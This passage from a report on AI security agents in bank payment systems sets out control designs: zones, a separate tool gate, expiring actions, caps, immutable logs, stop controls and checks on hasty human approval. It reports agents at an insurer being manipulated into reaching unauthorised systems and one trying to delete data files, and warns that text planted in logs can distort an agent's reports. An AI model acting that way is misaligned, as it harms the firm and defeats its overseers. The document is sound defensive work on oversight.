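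Shared suppliers create the same dependence on a larger scale. *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (King, 2026) reports that a Google Cloud failure in October 2026 disrupted several British banks at once, and that customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and others reported problems. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update also shut down payment systems, according to J.P. Morgan, though a rule against AI agents would not have blocked it.

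Suppose the bank in the 2 p.m. case has barred its agent from the message-release server but lets it manage accounts across the office network. The server and the office network use the same directory. The agent detects a service account logging in from an unfamiliar machine and disables the account, as it has correctly done with dozens of office accounts. The release software uses that account, so it can no longer log in, and payments stop. Payments would also stop if the agent isolated the login server or blocked the wrong section of the network.

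For exclusion to work, the bank has to define it by what an action can stop, not by where the agent runs. It needs a reliable list of everything the payment core depends on, including services that other companies provide. It can then bar agents from those services too, but this would take away some of their most useful powers elsewhere, since disabling an account in the shared directory is a standard way to stop an intruder. It could instead build a separate directory and network for payments, which costs money and gives staff a second set of systems to patch. Keeping the shared directory and marking certain accounts as off limits would be cheaper, but somebody has to keep the marks up to date, and an engineer who moves the release software without telling the SOC may well forget to mark its new account.

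## Rules and technical limits for partial permission

Instead of excluding agents entirely, a bank can let one isolate office laptops on its own, act on the shared directory only with approval, and only read logs from the payment core. Most authorities that have written about AI in finance favour such arrangements. But few of their documents are binding, and none of the documents discussed here lists what a security agent may do in a payment system. The bank has to decide that itself and enforce its decision with software the agent can't change.

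### What the law requires

The EU's main binding rules are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 9 requires firms to design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly during an attack. It also lets them use automatic isolation of affected systems, so DORA does not require a human to approve every containment. The same article requires firms to test and approve changes to their systems, so an agent that patches programs or rewrites firewall rules is probably harder to reconcile with DORA than one that disconnects a laptop.

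DORA, as the EU adopted it in 2022, does not list payment system operators among the firms it covers, although it requires the European Commission to consider adding them. The ECB oversees the euro area's most important payment systems under a separate regulation, which applies the CPSS-IOSCO principles. If the bank in the 2 p.m. case were in the EU, DORA would govern its message-release server but not the RTGS system that receives the messages.

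The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and one high-risk category is critical infrastructure. A defensive agent in a payment system seems to fall outside that category for two reasons. First, the category covers only road traffic, energy and water supply, and "critical digital infrastructure". The Act relies on a list in another EU law for that last term, and the list puts banking and financial market infrastructure under separate headings. Second, the category applies to safety components, and according to an explanatory recital, components meant solely for cybersecurity are not safety components.

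British rules focus on the service rather than the technology. The Bank of England and its banking supervision arm require banks and payment system operators to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service, and to be able to stay within it. The limit applies whether an intruder, an engineer or an agent caused the outage. The rules allow a bank to let an agent contain attacks, but the bank has to show that it could recover within that limit from the agent's worst mistake.

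### What regulators recommend

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, issued draft guidance on AI in June 2026. It suggested that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval. It also suggested giving each agent its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and a "kill switch" that lets people halt it.

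The FSB's draft recommends restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment. This recommendation concerns agents that execute financial transactions, so it does not clearly support keeping security agents out of the payment core. Elsewhere, the draft encourages firms to consider using agents for cyber defence, possibly against attacks by other agents.

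The final version came out on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes its 12 practices as voluntary and adaptable to a firm's size and risks. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now calls intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A bank that copied an analyst's permissions to its agent would be treating the agent like an employee, as the FSB no longer suggests.

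The FSB also sees risk in excluding AI. In its final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), it warns that firms that do not adopt AI may become less able to detect and manage cyber threats.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the US deposit insurer and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their main guidance on model risk. The new guidance, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns about agents on their own.

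The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, but it indicates what examiners may ask about. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists factors such as how serious and reversible an action is, how independently the system works and how broad its permissions are. The OCC gives the example that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents.

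The same test would rank an agent that can disable the service account above a much more advanced one that only reads logs. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider human approval for consequential decisions, records detailed enough to reconstruct what an AI system did, and ways to suspend it and reverse harmful actions. The framework mostly concerns ordinary business such as lending, fraud detection and customer service, so banks have to work out how these ideas apply to containing an attack.

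### Zones around the payment core

A bank can divide its systems into an office network, a payment core and a boundary between them, and give the agent different credentials in each. The FSB's draft similarly advises firms to separate their most valuable systems from the rest of the network.

The boundary includes the shared directory, the login server, the internal firewalls and the software that creates virtual servers, because an agent could stop payments through any of them. It also includes the accounts of employees who approve payments. DFSA's paper, which is research rather than guidance, distinguishes controlling an agent's permitted actions from controlling the outcomes. A bank may permit its agent to disable accounts without intending it to stop the afternoon's payments.

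Zones limit the damage if an intruder hijacks the agent or the agent goes beyond its task. They also slow the response when an attack crosses from one zone to another. If an intruder moves from a laptop to a login server in a different zone, the agent has to stop at the boundary and hand the case to a person, just as the attack becomes more serious.

The agent would have read-only access to the core. The safest way to provide it is to send copies of the core's logs out through a one-way link and let the agent read the copies. An intruder who controls the agent then has no connection back into the core, and the agent's searches can't slow down the machines that release payments. The drawback is that the agent gets its information after a short delay and with some detail missing. For example, if the logs don't record which programs are currently running on a server, a person has to check.

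Read-only access still carries risks. Payment logs contain customers' details, so the bank should remove whatever the agent does not need. An intruder could also plant false text in the logs, and the one-way link would not prevent that text from distorting the agent's reports to the manager.

### A gate between the agent and its tools

The bank can give the agent a fixed list of actions in the office network and at the boundary, such as isolating a laptop or blocking an outside address for an hour. The list has to be specific, because an agent with a general command line can do almost anything its account allows, regardless of its instructions.

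The list also has no force if the agent holds the passwords needed to carry out the actions, because it could then go around the list. A separate program, the gate, should hold them. The agent sends the gate a short form with the action, the target and the duration. The gate applies fixed rules and then carries out the action, refers it to a person or refuses it. Before isolating a machine, for example, it might check that:

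- the action and the type of target are on the list;
- nothing in the payment core depends on the machine;
- another machine can take over its work;
- the agent has not reached its limit for the hour.

These checks take a fraction of a second, so the gate slows the agent noticeably only when it has to call a person. Because the gate does not read logs or the agent's reasoning, an attacker can't change its rules by planting text there. For the same reason, a high confidence score from the agent should never allow an action that is not on the list.

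The DIGIT article describes a case from the FSB's final report that shows why the gate should be separate. During tests at a large life insurer, agents could be manipulated into trying to reach systems they were not authorised to use, and one tried to delete data files. A gate would receive such attempts as requests, refuse them and record them. Repeated refusals would also be a sign that something is wrong with the agent.

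A gate can't stop a mistaken action that the rules permit, such as isolating a healthy laptop. It also depends on an accurate record of what the core needs. If the gate finds no entry for a machine, it should treat the machine as part of the core and call someone. This will delay some harmless actions, but the opposite rule would let the agent disconnect a core server missing from the record.

### Actions that end unless a person renews them

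The gate can give every action an end time. A mistaken containment then ends by itself even if nobody notices it, which lowers the cost of being wrong. Suppose that wrongly disabling the service account costs the bank $100,000 a minute in disrupted payments. A 200-minute outage then costs $20 million, as in the earlier example where acting at once saved $5 million and the threshold was 80%. If the action ends after ten minutes, the cost of a mistake falls to $1 million:

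C = 10 × $100,000 = $1 million

threshold = 1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17%

The bank saves the full $5 million only if someone takes over within the ten minutes. Otherwise the action lapses and the intruder can carry on, so the right duration depends on how quickly staff respond. Ten minutes is reasonable if staff nearly always respond within six during drills, but if the night manager takes an hour, a ten-minute action would mostly postpone the theft.

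A person must decide whether to renew an action. If the agent could renew its own actions, or repeat one as soon as it lapsed, a series of ten-minute holds could last for hours. The gate should therefore block a second identical action on the same target until someone has reviewed the first.

A ten-minute interruption also does far more harm just before the payment system closes than at 2 p.m., so the bank can set the gate to shorten or forbid automatic actions late in the day.

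### Caps, logs, a stop control and rollback

A cap limits how much the agent can disrupt before a person gets involved. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 and the agent may isolate 20 an hour, a faulty update to its language model can cost at most $10,000 an hour through such mistakes. The same cap is far too low for a ransomware attack that infects 200 laptops, because the agent would need ten hours to isolate them all. The analyst on duty therefore has to be able to raise the cap within minutes.

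The number of machines isolated is a crude measure of disruption. A better cap would assign points to each target, perhaps one for a laptop and 25 for a file server, and limit the total per hour. It would also forbid the agent from isolating the last working machine that provides a service, even if points remained.

A cap set by one bank does not stop the same agent from making the same mistake at others. The agent's supplier could add a cap across banks, for instance by pausing automatic actions if the agent starts to disable similar accounts at several banks within a few minutes. But if those banks were really under attack, the pause would help the attackers, so the supplier would have to warn its customers immediately, and they would have to be ready to respond without the agent.

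Logs help people find the cause of a mistake and limit how long its effects last, though they don't prevent a first mistake. The FSB's draft suggests recording an agent's reasoning at each decision, the tools and data it used, and the result. It also advises firms to look for agents that search more databases than their task requires. The gate should keep its own record of every request, including refused ones, where the agent can't edit it.

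Recording each action before carrying it out takes milliseconds and ensures that no action goes unrecorded. But the bank has to decide what the gate does when the log is unavailable. If the gate refuses to act, an intruder can disable the defence by crashing the log server. For laptops, the gate might keep its own temporary record and continue, while at the boundary it should probably stop and call a person.

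The stop control can also limit an agent without shutting it off. The FSB's draft includes gradual reductions that move a system from autonomous to human operation. A bank might have one setting that sends all requests to a person and another that cuts the agent off entirely. Both should work by withdrawing the gate's permission to act for the agent, because a hijacked agent might ignore an instruction to stop.

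Any analyst on duty should be able to use the stop control without asking a manager. Stopping the agent should not automatically cancel containments already in force, because an intruder could otherwise escape from an isolated laptop by provoking someone into stopping the agent. Stopping the agent also deprives the bank of its fastest means of investigation, so the SOC has to practise working without it.

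Staff also need to practice rollback, because when they enable a disabled account again, the bank has a queue of payments and is not sure which ones went out before the account stopped working. Staff have to compare the queue with the RTGS system's record before they release anything. DFSA calls the aim "trusted recovery", meaning that the service is running again and the bank can rely on its identities, data and transaction records. If the comparison takes 20 minutes in a drill, a ten-minute containment delays payments for half an hour, and the bank should use that longer time when it estimates the cost of a mistake. At $100,000 a minute, C would be $3 million and the threshold would rise from 17% to about 38%.

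Rehearsals can include attacks that use AI. According to the FSB's draft, a British industry group added such scenarios in 2026 to a library that financial firms share for exercises. In one, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's internal controls and create staff accounts, then uses the accounts for theft and fraud. A bank could run this scenario against its defending agent to see whether the gate, the caps and the people on call respond as planned.

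### Permissions for the 2 p.m. login

The bank in the 2 p.m. case could set out its limits in a table like this one. The numbers are examples, and each bank would set its own.

| Where | What the agent may do alone | What needs approval first | Whom the agent calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | Isolate up to 20 laptops an hour, suspend an employee's account for an hour, block an outside address for an hour | Isolating a server, or exceeding the cap | The analyst on duty |
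| Boundary | Block an unfamiliar machine from the payment core for ten minutes, once, if two separate records show no reason for its login | Disabling an account that the core uses, changing a firewall rule, isolating the login server | The incident manager and the payments manager on duty |
| Message-release server | Read copied logs and report | The agent can only recommend; a person or a playbook carries out any action | The payments manager on duty, then a named deputy after three minutes |

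At 2 p.m. the agent reads the alert and immediately calls the payments manager. The agent may not act on the service account or the release server. The gate finds nothing about the unfamiliar machine in the record of planned changes or the register of machines, so it lets the agent block that machine from the core until about 2:10. Payments from the usual server continue.

The gate requires two records because a missing change record alone is not enough evidence. In the earlier example, it put the probability of an attack at only about 17%, below the 38% needed once rollback time is included. A second, independent finding would raise the probability above that threshold.

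If an engineer moved the release software that morning without recording the move, the block will stop genuine payments. The manager can call the engineering team, learn this in a few minutes and lift the block. If nobody can explain the machine, the manager can have the account disabled, or restricted to the usual server, while the incident manager starts a wider search.

The agent may not lift the block itself, even if it finds a note that seems to explain what happened, because an intruder could have written it. Letting an agent undo a containment can be as dangerous as letting it impose one. Greenberg Traurig reports that OCC examiners may pay closer attention to systems that release fraud holds, presumably for the same reason.

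If neither the manager nor the deputy answers, the block ends at 2:10 and the intruder can use the account again. A playbook could then hold only payments to new recipients until someone answers. The bank could tolerate this for much longer than a full block.

A fixed rule could also impose the ten-minute block, and faster than the agent could request it. A bank with such a rule has little reason to give the agent this permission. The agent would still be useful for investigating the machine during those ten minutes, when the manager has to decide and knows almost nothing about the machine.

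The table offers little protection against an intruder who has taken over the usual server or who sends a payment in the first second. The bank needs other controls for these cases, such as limits on payment size and a second approval for new recipients.

### Whether approval under time pressure is real

Much of the table depends on managers who have a few minutes to approve or reject a proposal. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC looks at whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A manager could easily lack all three at 2:03 p.m., because she has only the agent's summary to read, her director will ask why if she ignores the warning, and her screen offers only "approve" and "reject". The FSB's draft describes the idea that human involvement ensures effective oversight as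 a misconception.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, support that warning. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it missed the problem about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

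These were students in a simulator. A manager responsible for a bank's payments may be more careful because she knows how much an outage costs. But she would probably also have less evidence than the students, whose instruments showed the correct information if they checked.

If approvers did let through two-thirds of wrong proposals, approval would improve an agent's record only slightly. In Canale's simulation, the system took 16 containment actions a day, two of them mistaken. An approver like the students would reduce the mistakes to about 1.3 a day. To get below one mistake per hundred actions, the approver would have to stop about 93% of the wrong proposals without rejecting any of the right ones.

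Banks could easily miss careless approval, because a careless approver's record looks much like a careful one's. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals and five are wrong. Someone who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, while someone who catches four of the five mistakes and accepts all the good proposals has a rate of 96%. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations. This is worthwhile, but a high approval rate may only mean that the agent is usually right.

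A bank can measure more directly how well managers catch mistakes by planting some in the proposals they review during a trial. An approver who rejects all of ten planted proposals might still miss up to 26% of real mistakes, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 10% takes about 30 planted proposals, all rejected, so the bank would want to pool results across its managers. It would also want to run most of these tests as announced drills, since a manager who suspects a test may hesitate in a real attack.

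The design of the approval screen probably matters as much as the person using it. In the 2 p.m. case, the gate could show the manager the change record, the machine's entry in the register and the number of payments waiting, all taken directly from the source, not from the agent's summary. She should see the strongest innocent explanation next to the suspected attack, and be able to choose a milder action, such as holding payments to new recipients, so that she isn't limited to stopping everything or doing nothing when she is unsure.

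The rules also need to define what her silence means. If an unanswered request counts as approval, she has only a veto. If it counts as refusal, an intruder benefits from attacking when nobody will answer. For drastic actions, the bank can treat silence as refusal only if it has arranged a milder response in the meantime, like the playbook that takes over at 2:10.

People are likely to approve actions more carefully before an attack than during one. The FSB's draft describes a large international bank whose agent looks for new patterns of fraud and writes rules to intercept them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect, and ordinary software then applies it to payments at full speed. The agent has helped create or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year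 compared with the same period in 2025, though other changes may have contributed.

A security agent could work the same way. It might study the release server's logs and propose a rule that the service account may log in only from two named machines. Engineers could run the rule against last year's logs, find that it would have blocked the backup site during a test in March, and correct it before switching it on. At 2 p.m. the rule would act in under a second, but the people who approved it would have had days to find its mistakes. However, this works only against attack methods that the agent or the engineers foresaw.
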